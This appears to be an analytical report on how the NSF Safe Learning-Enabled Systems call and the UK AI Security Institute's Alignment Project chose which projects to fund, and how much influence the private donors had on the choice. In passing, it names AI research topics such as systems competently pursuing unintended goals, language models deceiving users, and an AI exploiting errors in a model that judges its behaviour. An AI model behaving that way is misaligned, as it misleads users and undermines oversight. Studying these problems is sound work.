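# Whose review norms prevail in AI safety calls funded jointly by governments and private donors

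## How public agencies and private donors choose research projects

A co-funded call is an invitation for research proposals funded jointly by a public body and private donors or companies. Two such calls have supported research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 and 2024 with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with companies, foundations and other governments' agencies. Public agencies and private donors tend to choose projects differently, so the partners in a co-funded call have to decide whose process to use.

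### Merit review and funder discretion

In merit review, outside experts judge proposals against published criteria, and agency staff recommend awards based on their advice. Under the general rules of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency employee in charge of a proposal, called a programme officer, picks the reviewers, usually three to ten specialists from outside the agency. They judge the proposal on its potential to advance knowledge (intellectual merit) and to benefit society (broader impacts). The programme officer then weighs their advice and recommends an award or a refusal.

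Under funder discretion, the funder's own staff or donors choose the projects. They may seek outside advice but do not have to follow it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, works largely this way. A staff member investigates a possible grant and presents the case to senior leaders, who often defer to the colleague who knows the field best. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* cites one grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. That speed is exceptional, since the organization's investigations typically take one to three months. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months.

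Coefficient Giving defends its method on grounds of expected value. A $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many, on average, as a grant certain to prevent 500, but a funder that makes such bets must accept that many will achieve nothing. On this view, committees filter out the unusual ideas that produce the rare large successes. The organisation points to its 2017 grant to the laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Baker had struggled to attract sustained money from traditional sources for machine learning in protein design. Coefficient Giving chose this example with hindsight, and it also lists grants that have so far achieved little, so the example does not test whether the approach works. Coefficient Giving also argues that governments have less room for such bets because they must justify their decisions to voters.

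Neither organisation relies purely on merit review or purely on funder discretion. In its 2008 explainer *Merit Review Facts*, NSF told applicants that review panels do not make funding decisions and that a proposal rated "Excellent" by every reviewer may still not be funded. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, programme staff may also consider the variety of approaches, the chance of a risky breakthrough or the needs of a new research area when they assemble a portfolio, the whole set of projects that a call funds.

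Programme officers have gained more discretion since the US call closed. In a staff memorandum of 1 December 2025, NSF (2025) cut the usual minimum number of reviews from three to two and allowed an employee to write one of them in rare cases where outside reviewers fail to respond. It also announced that programme officers would be able to recommend some awards without a panel discussion. NSF attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. They came too late to affect the 2023 and 2024 awards, but "merit review" at NSF is now a looser process than it was then.

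Private donors can also have internal checks on staff discretion. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described a "50/40/10 rule" that Open Philanthropy had adopted by March 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a specialist's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent could go ahead on the specialist's judgment alone, subject to basic checks for risk to the organisation. Specialists also hear outside opinion through close ties with well-informed people in their fields, but without published criteria or a count of votes.

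The AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to classify. In an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, AISI researchers called Research Sponsors helped shortlisted applicants refine their proposals before the final assessment, as the institute explained in *Grants*. NSF reviewers don't do this. A public body can therefore bring its own discretionary practices to a co-funded call, so a discretionary choice in the UK call does not necessarily come from a private partner.

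### Six decisions in place of one

Selecting projects involves at least six decisions, so "Who chose the projects?" is too coarse a question for a call with several partners. The first decision is the scope, the text that says which research topics are eligible and which are excluded. The table compares NSF's usual practice with Coefficient Giving's. The information on Coefficient Giving comes mainly from its *Grantmaking Process*.

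| Decision | Merit review at NSF | Funder discretion at Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scope | The agency publishes a call with topics and exclusions | Specialist staff set priorities for their field |
| Who may apply | Any institution that meets the published conditions | Mostly people and organisations that staff have found; open calls are occasional |
| Who picks the reviewers | The programme officer | No outside review is necessary; a manager or senior colleague reads the case |
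| Who ranks | Reviewers rate proposals and the programme officer turns their advice into recommendations | The investigator argues for a grant and senior staff agree or refuse |
| Who signs the award | A division director approves and a grants officer commits the money | Senior leaders approve, then a legally separate funder such as Good Ventures makes the grant |
| Who supervises afterwards | The programme officer receives annual and final reports | The investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and by default requires no formal report |

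The outside funder has the final say by law on grants that Coefficient Giving's leaders conditionally approve. But more than 99.5 percent of those grants go on to receive money, so the funder's signature is close to a formality in practice.

A funding partner with no say at one stage of selection can still influence the outcome at another, because each stage considers only what earlier stages have left. In the US call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the donors had no vote on awards, and the agency stated that they would "only observe" the review. But the same document describes the programme as building on the "joint goals" of NSF and the two philanthropies, and it excludes whole lines of work, including research on securing learning systems against adversaries. If the donors helped decide those exclusions, they influenced every award without scoring proposals. The phrase "joint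 goals" is consistent with that, but it does not establish who drafted the exclusions.

Eligibility rules can also override a donor's preferences. NSF accepted proposals only from US universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds individuals, companies and foreign institutions, but none of these could have led a project in the US call, however highly Coefficient Giving's staff rated them. AISI invited applications from universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025).

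A partner's influence also depends on when it votes. The AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. Shortlisting removed about seven in eight applications, and more than half of the shortlisted proposals were funded. A partner who voted only on full proposals would have had no say over most of the rejections.

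### The two calls and their partners

NSF published the US call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The programme was for foundational research that would let designers of learning-enabled systems, which have machine-learning components (autonomous vehicles and diagnostic tools, for example), support safety claims with rigorous evidence from experiments or mathematical proofs. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to support the programme. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the first awards totalled $10.9 million across 11 projects.

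Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which assesses charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and opened its funds to other donors on a larger scale (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It was still called Open Philanthropy when it partnered in the US call.

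AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million for research on AI alignment, which asks how to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human oversight. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first partners, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders had joined, total funding had reached £27 million,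 and AISI had announced the first 60 awards.

The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. According to *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has since closed applications and considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, so there is only one round of awards to judge by. AISI's list of backers includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. The calls therefore differ in their private partners as well as in country, agency and subject, and comparing their portfolios cannot by itself isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

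### Why each side wants a joint call

The most obvious benefit to a donor of funding research through NSF is reach. NSF already solicits proposals from universities across the United States, finds specialists to read them and administers the grants. Open Philanthropy wrote that NSF would "regrant" its money. It had used intermediaries before. Toner mentions its support for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that backed the first dedicated round of academic grants in a new field. Coefficient Giving points to expertise as a general reason for such arrangements, describing a 2022 competition that awarded $150 million to other grantmakers in areas where they had "greater expertise".

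Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight research at around $12 million (Open Philanthropy was the news site's main funder). NSF's planned $10 million a year was nearly as large, and only part of it had to come from the donors.

A joint call may also give a young field more public credibility. When NSF announced the first awards, it said its commitment to AI safety sent "a clear message to the AI research community". Scientists who doubted a philanthropist's priorities might take the same topic more seriously if a government agency backed it. Donors rarely give this as a reason, so this motive is an inference from what they stood to gain.

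The public bodies gain money, computing credits and research on a topic that their ordinary programmes may cover thinly. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" at the launch. Ministers also hoped to increase trust in AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a remedy. Mia Glaese of OpenAI said in the same announcement that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions and approaches. These reasons all come from press releases, so they are the motives each side was willing to state in public. OpenAI and Anthropic also build the systems under study, which gives them a commercial interest in both the findings and the public's trust.

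A donor that joins a government call gives up some control over which projects are funded. Coefficient Giving holds that consensus weeds out distinctive ideas, yet Open Philanthropy put $5 million into a process in which outside reviewers advised and NSF alone decided. Its staff may have thought that agreeing on the call's scope would narrow the choice of projects enough. Or they may have wanted more academics working on safety and cared less about which projects won. These explanations imply different amounts of donor influence, and the size of the grant is consistent with both.

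### What it would mean for one side's norms to prevail

A partner's norms prevail in a decision when the people making it act as that partner ordinarily would and the other ordinarily would not. Which partner's norms prevail may differ across the six decisions. In a more demanding sense, a partner's norms prevail over the whole portfolio when the call funds projects that the other partner, choosing alone, would not have funded. Nobody ran the same applications through both methods, so any such claim about the portfolio has to rest on indirect evidence.

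The written rules of each call show who held formal power, but not how they used it. Financial records can show whether a partner earmarked its contribution, restricting it to certain applicants, countries or topics, and the partners' own statements indicate what they believed they were funding. Lists of awards describe the winning projects but omit the rejected proposals, so a reader cannot tell whether the awards reflect the selectors' preferences or the mix of applications. Other calls by the same funders offer a rough baseline for what each does alone or with different partners. Studies of peer review and staff discretion, mostly from other fields, give some idea of how much the selection method affects the outcome.

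There would be strong evidence that private norms prevailed if a donor's staff had a binding vote, if the donor had an enforceable earmark, or if awards repeatedly went to proposals that the donor had favoured and outside reviewers had rated poorly. A portfolio that resembles the donor's other grants would be much weaker evidence, because applicants write their proposals to fit the call's scope and the agency's reviewers may have liked the same work anyway.

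## The written rules of the US call: the National Science Foundation decides and the donors observe

Under the rules in call NSF 23-562, NSF alone selected projects for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe. The donors had more room to influence the call's scope, which repeats ideas and phrases from earlier writing on AI safety. NSF did not state who drafted the scope.

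### From submission to award

Applicants sent NSF a full proposal without first submitting a letter of intent or preliminary proposal, so the call had no shortlisting stage at which a partner could have removed applications. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and have a senior role in at most two awards over the life of the programme.

NSF first checked that each proposal met the formal requirements. The project description could be up to 15 pages long and had to contain four sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". NSF would return a proposal without review if any section was missing.

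A programme officer then picked the outside reviewers. Applicants could suggest reviewers or ask NSF to avoid certain people, but the officer did not have to follow either suggestion. Reviewers could work separately, meet as a panel or do both, and they normally gave each proposal a rating and a written explanation. The call listed four programme officers from three divisions of NSF's computing directorate as contacts, and nobody from either philanthropy.

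Reviewers applied NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and strength on one could not make up for neglecting the other. Under both, they considered how original the idea was, how well the team had planned the work, and whether the team had the skills and resources to do it. Four more criteria applied only to this programme, and they matched the required headings:

- Components: which parts of the system use machine learning, and why they suit that system.
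- Rationale: what safety means for the system from end to end, in plain language, and why it is critical there.
- Safety plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and an automated or interactive technique for establishing how far it is safe.
- Validation: how the team will test those techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

NSF published no weights for the six criteria, so programme officers had to use judgment when choosing between a brilliant idea with a thin validation plan and a modest idea with a thorough one.

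The programme officer's recommendation then went to the division director and, for an approved award, to a grants officer, who checked the business and financial side. Applicants received an explanation of the decision and the reviews, without the reviewers' names. Everyone who made a decision in this process worked for NSF, and no step required the donors' agreement. Under the written rules, projects were selected according to NSF's norms, including the programme officer's freedom to depart from the reviewers' ratings.

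### What the donors could see

NSF said the donors would observe the review process and have access to "proposal and review information", such as panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. It would also give them information from the researchers' annual and final reports.

The access extended beyond winning proposals, so the donors may have learned which unsuccessful teams wanted to work on safety and what outside experts thought of them. This information is valuable to an organisation whose staff look for people to fund, and the call did not limit how the donors could use it in their own grantmaking.

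NSF barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This stopped a donor from openly backing an applicant and then watching reviewers discuss the application. The call did not prevent researchers whom Open Philanthropy already funded from applying, or from reviewing proposals in which they had no conflict of interest.

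NSF gave another partner, Amazon, less access than the philanthropies in a call on fairness in AI with an August 2021 deadline. It told applicants that Amazon would neither observe the review nor receive proposals. Amazon would learn only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category, until NSF passed on the names and budgets of the winning teams. Amazon would then pay its share directly to the researchers under its own agreements, and it could require reports, calls and site visits. The philanthropies could watch the selection, but Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million to NSF to distribute, and NSF supervised the projects. Amazon's commercial interest in unpublished ideas may explain part of the difference.

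Observers can influence a decision without voting on it. Reviewers may speak differently when a funder is listening, and a programme officer who hopes for another donation may hesitate to recommend a project the donor would dislike. NSF did not specify whether the donors' staff would sit in on panels or only read the paperwork, and the written rules do not show whether anyone deferred to the donors.

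### AI safety ideas in the scope

When NSF published the call, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told colleagues online that it followed a year of negotiation. He thanked Open Philanthropy for paying part of the cost and called its support essential. He did not name the negotiators or describe what they had disagreed about. The donors therefore probably had a say in the text, but he did not attribute any sentence to them.

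The call's wording is closest to Hendrycks's own work. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed a research agenda for machine learning (ML) with four parts: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them for hazards, aligning them with human values, and reducing wider risks such as cyberattacks. NSF's call opens with nearly the same sentence as the paper. It also contains the same criticism of ordinary testing, that checking a model on a fixed set of examples reveals little about conditions outside that set. Both texts include warnings about "unknown unknowns".

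NSF also wanted developers to prevent a failure in which a system skilfully does the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that learns to reach a coin in a fixed position. If the coin is moved, the agent may still navigate competently, but to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this failure from incompetence, because making a system more capable may fix incompetence but also make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues also includes this failure, with the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight but picks the wrong destination.

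The passage on examining a model's internal logic most closely parallels a text from Open Philanthropy itself. The organisation ran its own call for alignment research in 2021, and *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) is the part that the researcher Chris Olah wrote. Olah observed that testing catches the safety problems that developers anticipate, but not the ones they never think to test for. To find those, he wanted researchers to translate trained neural networks into algorithms that people can read. NSF gave the same reason for looking inside models but asked for less. It said that safety might require inspection "in some instances", and it did not expect anyone to work towards understanding a whole network.

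NSF also excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had discussed a similar problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Many measures of safety improve whenever a model becomes more capable in general. For example, image classifiers with higher accuracy also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. Hendrycks and Mazeika called safety research's side effects on general ability "capabilities externalities" and asked researchers to measure safety and general ability together, to show that safety had improved more than it would have by default.

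| Subject | NSF's call | Earlier wording | Source of the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why safety matters now | AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and enter use "in high-stakes settings" | ML systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" and enter use "in high-stakes settings" | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Limits of testing | "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" | "trained and tested pointwise using specific cases" | Hendrycks and colleagues |
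| Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal | "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one" | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* |
| Looking inside models | "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | "reverse engineer" trained networks into "human-understandable algorithms" | Bergal and Beckstead |
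| Safety through better performance | Excludes gains from better "accuracy on standard tasks" | "Increasing standard accuracy clearly advances general capabilities" | *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* |

The passages on why safety matters and on the limits of testing match the 2021 paper so closely that whoever drafted them had almost certainly read it or a text based on it. The other three matches are looser, and by 2023 any well-read computer scientist could have come across those ideas without a donor's help.

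Even the close matches do not show who drafted the call, since NSF staff could have borrowed from a published paper themselves. Hendrycks had ties to both sides, holding fellowships from NSF and from Open Philanthropy when he wrote the 2022 paper. The call therefore proves that AI safety writing shaped the scope, but not that Open Philanthropy brought that writing in. That is a reasonable inference, given the year of negotiation, the organisation's own 2021 call and NSF's statement that the programme built on the partners' joint goals.

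### Engineering requirements and the exclusion of security

Much of the call comes from the older engineering tradition of formal verification, in which researchers state precisely what a system must do and then try to prove mathematically that it does so. Researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machines such as aircraft or cars, often use these methods because failures can kill people. NSF used their vocabulary throughout. It wanted "end-to-end" safety guarantees, precise specifications and explicit assumptions about the environment, and it listed program analysis, synthesis and verification among the suitable techniques. It also wanted teams to try their methods on real systems, including "sub-scale" ones, a term that fits physical systems such as model aircraft better than it fits chatbots.

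NSF accepted that it might be impossible to verify a system for every possible input, and it repeatedly let applicants choose between a mathematical and an empirical notion of safety. The eligible systems ranged from autonomous vehicles to "foundational" systems that others adapt for many purposes, a description that fits large language models.

Researchers from the two traditions described the programme differently. Hendrycks presented it to AI safety researchers as money for empirical safety research. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a meeting that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for grantees and other researchers, describes a programme on the safety of autonomous systems and names control and robotics as its "catalyst". The call's text supports both descriptions. Each side may have bargained for the passages it cared about, but NSF staff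 who simply wanted a broad call could also have written it this way. Hendrycks remarked that broad calls are common at NSF.

The exclusion of security research, such as work on attacks that alter an image so that a classifier misreads it, is harder to trace to the AI safety side. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this subject its own section in their agenda, and Hendrycks and Mazeika listed it first among unsolved problems in their 2022 paper. They reasoned that a capable AI system might itself exploit errors in another model that is supposed to judge its behaviour. If the donors had simply handed NSF the AI safety agenda, this topic would probably have been in scope. The exclusion more likely reflects a wish to avoid overlap with other NSF programmes that fund computer security.

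The boundary was also difficult to apply. NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events and asked for tests under "appropriately pessimistic" conditions. A team that searches for the worst possible input to test a car's vision system uses much the same mathematics as a team that defends the car against an attacker. An applicant could make such a project eligible by describing the danger as bad weather instead of sabotage, and the programme officer would have to decide whether the difference was real. At the 2025 workshop, one of the four working groups covered attacks and defences, so the exclusion evidently did not match how researchers divided the field.

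### Did the call bar research that advances capabilities?

Hendrycks told readers of his announcement that research with high capabilities externalities was explicitly out of scope, and he quoted NSF's exclusion of safety gained through better standard performance. One reader disagreed, interpreting the rule as excluding only projects that make a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. Under that interpretation, the rule might still allow work that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and what is happening around it). It might also allow tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for building stronger systems than safer ones.

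The wording favours the narrower interpretation. NSF's exclusion depends on how a project produces safety, whereas capabilities externalities are the project's side effects on capabilities. Suppose a team develops a way to inspect a model's internal logic, uses it to find dangerous behaviour, and also discovers how to train the model at half the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the cheaper training against the project, but NSF would not, because the safety benefit does not come from it. NSF also invited methods for improving performance by adapting a system's internal logic, and never asked applicants to measure their effect on general capabilities.

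The exclusion may also have a simpler explanation, which is that it stops applicants from relabelling ordinary machine learning research as safety research. Any funder of a new programme would want to prevent that, and two other rules in the same paragraph of the call do so too. They exclude projects that apply existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics, and projects on learning systems that do not also focus on safety. If the donors asked for a ban on work that speeds up AI progress, the rule NSF adopted is much weaker. It suits merit review better than such a ban would, because a reviewer can usually tell from a proposal whether accuracy is the main goal but can only guess at the work's side effects.

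### How the required headings favoured some fields

The four compulsory sections could influence the portfolio before any reviewer read a proposal. For example, an engineer who wants to make a drone with a learned vision system safer would have planned most of what these sections require anyway. The vision system is the component. Safety means that the drone never comes within a set distance of an obstacle, and the assumptions might include a maximum wind speed. The safety plan could use software that monitors the drone and switches to a simpler controller when the vision system becomes unreliable. Validation means flying the drone, first in simulation and then in a laboratory.

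A researcher who wants to know whether a language model deceives its users has a harder task. Deception has no agreed mathematical definition, the model's environment includes anything a user might type, and the researcher may hope only to discover how deception arises, not to guarantee its absence. The proposal could still fit under the headings, since the call allowed empirical notions of safety and named interpretability as a possible method. But the researcher would have to promise a technique for establishing how safe the system is, when the project's purpose might be to learn whether one exists. A theorist with no particular system in mind would struggle to fill in the section on components.

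NSF would return a proposal that lacked one of the required sections, but not one with a weak section, so a determined applicant could always reach the reviewers. The requirements probably had larger effects before and after that check. Some researchers may have read them and decided not to apply. Reviewers also used the same four items as criteria, so a proposal that fitted them awkwardly could lose marks for each.

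The larger grants, called "Synergy" projects, also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return a proposal without a plan for them. NSF intended to fund up to four Synergy projects and up to five of the smaller "Foundation" projects at each deadline. At the maximum size of $1.5 million each, four Synergy projects would take $6 million of the $10 million available each year. The requirement for experiments counted against purely mathematical work. It did not necessarily favour robotics, because a language model is also a learning-enabled system and is often cheaper to experiment on than a vehicle.

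Applicants had some freedom in interpreting the requirements. The GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reported how one successful team interpreted "end-to-end" safety. Dr. Matni, the team's lead investigator, explained that some people take the term to mean a guarantee for a whole system instead of its separate parts, but his team applied it to the process of designing and then deploying a system. That flexibility helped people who already knew the debate about the term. Newcomers had less time to learn it, because *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* (Hunter, 2023) announced a question-and-answer session for 5 April 2023, about seven weeks before the first deadline.

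The compulsory headings came from NSF's own practice, not from the donors. NSF's call with Amazon also required special sections, three in that case, and carried the same warning that NSF would return incomplete proposals. The content of the four headings here owes more to verification than to the AI safety papers. If the headings tilted the competition, it was probably towards fields that NSF's computing directorate already knew well. Most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, although the reviewers' preferences or the mix of applicants could have produced the same result.

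## The written rules of the UK call: institute staff shortlist, a panel assesses and funders may score separately

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe NSF's selection of projects but not take part in it. The UK call gave its funders a larger role by letting each score applications by its own criteria. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not explain how much those scores would count. AISI's staff had a clearer and probably larger influence because they drew up the shortlist, and most unsuccessful applicants failed at that stage.

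### Eligibility and background checks

UK AISI published the rules in two documents when the call opened on 30 July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* covers the process from first application to final report. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) contains answers to applicants' questions, and AISI expanded it on 13 August after a webinar.

Researchers at universities, registered non-profits and companies could apply, though only some funders accepted companies. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. AISI offered to pair independent researchers with an organisation that would manage the money.

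AISI's scope was looser than NSF's. NSF had excluded security research, but AISI accepted work on software and hardware security if it was linked to AI safety and security risks. AISI also welcomed non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities. It encouraged researchers to apply even if they were unsure whether their topic qualified, and it would then decide.

Staff checked each applicant's legal registration and finances before anyone judged the science. Applicants had to supply information for these checks to both AISI and its funding partners, and both reserved the right to remove an application if the information was unsatisfactory. This right concerned matters such as fraud and financial stability, so a partner could not properly use it to reject a project it found uninteresting, but it still went further than any power NSF gave its donors. Applicants also agreed to let the partners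 process the data in their forms, so the partners may have been able to read applications from the start.

### The expression of interest and its five criteria

AISI drew up its shortlist from short applications called expressions of interest. Applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant research outputs and linked to a professional profile, so readers knew who was applying. NSF's applicants, by comparison, could write 15 pages, and every proposal that met the formal requirements went to reviewers.

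AISI sent eligible expressions of interest to its Research Sponsors, the institute's own researchers, who judged them on five criteria:

- Relevance: the research fits the project's aims and preferably one of its published priorities.
- Feasibility: the objectives and methods are clear, and the team can achieve them with the time and money available.
- Innovation: the idea is original and goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
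- Actionability: the project will produce tangible outputs, and the applicants can explain how others will use them.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

An application had to pass all five criteria. AISI also told applicants that it would evaluate expressions of interest "holistically". The two statements are compatible if each criterion has a minimum standard and staff then compare proposals on overall strength. Neither document contains weights or pass marks, so, as at NSF, the people applying the criteria had to decide how to balance one strength against another.

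Actionability is the closest match to NSF's broader impacts criterion, but it is narrower. Broader impacts covers benefits to society in general, including training students. AISI wanted to know how findings would reach the people who could apply them, and it asked applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators. Suppose a mathematician hopes to prove that a method for supervising AI systems works under certain assumptions. An NSF application could cite the value of the theorem and the students who would work on it. AISI would also want to know which developer or regulator might use the result, and how.

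This emphasis on use does not clearly come from the private partners. A government institute that advises ministers has its own reasons to want usable results, and companies that build AI systems would want them too. The criterion also didn't rule out theory, since AISI told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

AISI's staff did have their own priorities, however. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of an online forum about Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a core theme of the Alignment Project was to bring more experts in theory and software verification into safety research, including people new to the subject. The fields he named included complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Because relevance and innovation are broad criteria, Research Sponsors who shared Irving's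 aim could have favoured a theorist in a close case without breaking any rule, though AISI could also have encouraged theorists to apply and still judged everyone by the same standards.

### Weeks of joint revision

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor who knew the subject. The timetable allowed them four weeks to turn the expression of interest into a full proposal. Sponsors could advise on the research question, methods, risks and budget, and made a final check that the proposal met the project's standards before the applicant submitted it. AISI later wrote that its team had also helped applicants sharpen their "theory of change", their explanation of how the research would lead to the intended benefit.

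This help probably mattered most to newcomers, and AISI wanted applicants from fields new to alignment. An economist may have a good idea about incentives but know little about which questions alignment researchers have already tried to answer. A sponsor can explain this in a few conversations.

The revision also gave AISI staff influence over the content of the projects. A sponsor might suggest replacing one experiment with another or dropping part of the plan, and an applicant who wants a grant from the sponsor's institute has a strong reason to agree. The proposal the panel read could therefore reflect the sponsor's preferences as well as the applicant's. AISI has published only the results, and a list of funded projects does not show how much a sponsor changed.

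AISI had already used Research Sponsors in its Challenge Fund. The first version of its answers to applicants, published on launch day, includes a question about whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants may reuse their proposals "for the Challenge Fund", where AISI evidently meant the Alignment Project. This leftover wording suggests that AISI adapted its existing procedure for the new call, so the private partners probably did not design the sponsor system.

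### The panel and the board

The assigned sponsor had no further part in the assessment after the applicant submitted the full proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors reviewed the proposals and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the funding decisions. When AISI announced the awards, it described the same stage as the work of "expert reviewers and a moderation board". The moderation board is probably the Selection Board Panel.

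This arrangement resembles merit review, but AISI promised only that the panel would be independent of the Research Sponsors, so other AISI employees could have sat on it. The two documents do not name the members of the panel or the board, and they do not rule out members from the partner organisations. AISI also had outside expert advisers but gave them no stated role in selection.

### What "according to their own criteria" could mean

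In its guidance on the final assessment, UK AISI added that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" and that final decisions would be based on "this review(s)". This wording does not make clear whether the funders' scores went to the same board as the panel's. In its answers to applicants, UK AISI wrote more cautiously that "certain funders" might apply "additional scoring methodologies".

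The funders' scores may have been just extra advice, which the board would have seen alongside the panel's recommendations and could have ignored. The word "additional" fits this interpretation, as does AISI's statement at the webinar that the review committee made the final decision.

Alternatively, each funder may have used its scores to choose which of the approved projects to pay for. The panel would have decided which proposals were good enough, and a funder interested in economics, for example, could then have chosen the economics projects. The list of winners would stay close to the panel's recommendations unless an approved project found no funder. This arrangement is plausible because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in its model grant agreement for the Alignment Project that the terms applied only to projects it funded itself, and that partners might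 issue separate agreements with different terms.

The clause could also have given funders real power over selection. A funder might have backed a proposal the panel ranked low, or refused to pay for one the panel liked. The funder's discretion would then have replaced merit review for its share of the money. AISI required every application to pass all five criteria, which makes it less likely that a funder could have rescued a proposal that failed. But the rule would not have stopped a funder from choosing a proposal that barely passed instead of one the panel thought excellent.

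AISI had a practical reason to include such a clause regardless of what the partners wanted. The call offered companies venture capital, and an investor buying a share of a company would need to assess it as a business. A foreign government body may also have legal duties governing how it spends public money. The clause may have existed mainly for these cases.

The Canadian awards are the best public evidence that a partner funded a distinct set of projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had funded four Canadian projects through its own research programme, as part of the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute where two of the recipients work, reported that all four projects belong to holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research positions that CIFAR supports. CIFAR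 may have scored the applications itself and preferred researchers it already knew. It may equally have earmarked money for such researchers, or taken on the Canadian projects after the board had approved them. Amii did not report who scored the proposals.

Some partners may have had little chance to score applications. The original guidance did not list OpenAI or Microsoft among the funders, and the UK government announced their participation on 20 February 2026, together with the awards. If they joined only after the board had decided, their scores could not have affected the result, but they may have been involved earlier without publicity.

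No public record shows a funder using the clause. AISI's account of how it chose the projects mentions the expert reviewers and the board but no separate scores. That is weak evidence that no funder used the clause, because an announcement of 60 awards is unlikely to describe each partner's scoring. The written rules therefore show that AISI allowed funders some discretion, but not whether any funder used it.

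### Where applications failed

The table shows the results by stage. AISI reported only that it had received more than 800 applications, so the number rejected at shortlisting is somewhat higher than the table's figure.

| Stage | Applications considered | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate | Share of all unsuccessful applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 800 | 101 | 699 | 13% | 94% |
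| Final assessment | 101 | 60 | 41 | 59% | 6% |

About 94 percent of unsuccessful applications therefore failed before the independent panel saw them. Some of the 699 must have failed on eligibility or background checks rather than quality, but AISI has not published how many. Even if 200 did, Research Sponsors would still have made about 92 percent of the remaining rejections.

The high success rate at the final stage may partly reflect the money that new partners added after the launch. The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, and roughly one in three final-stage proposals would have succeeded. Shortlisting would still have accounted for about 91 percent of rejections.

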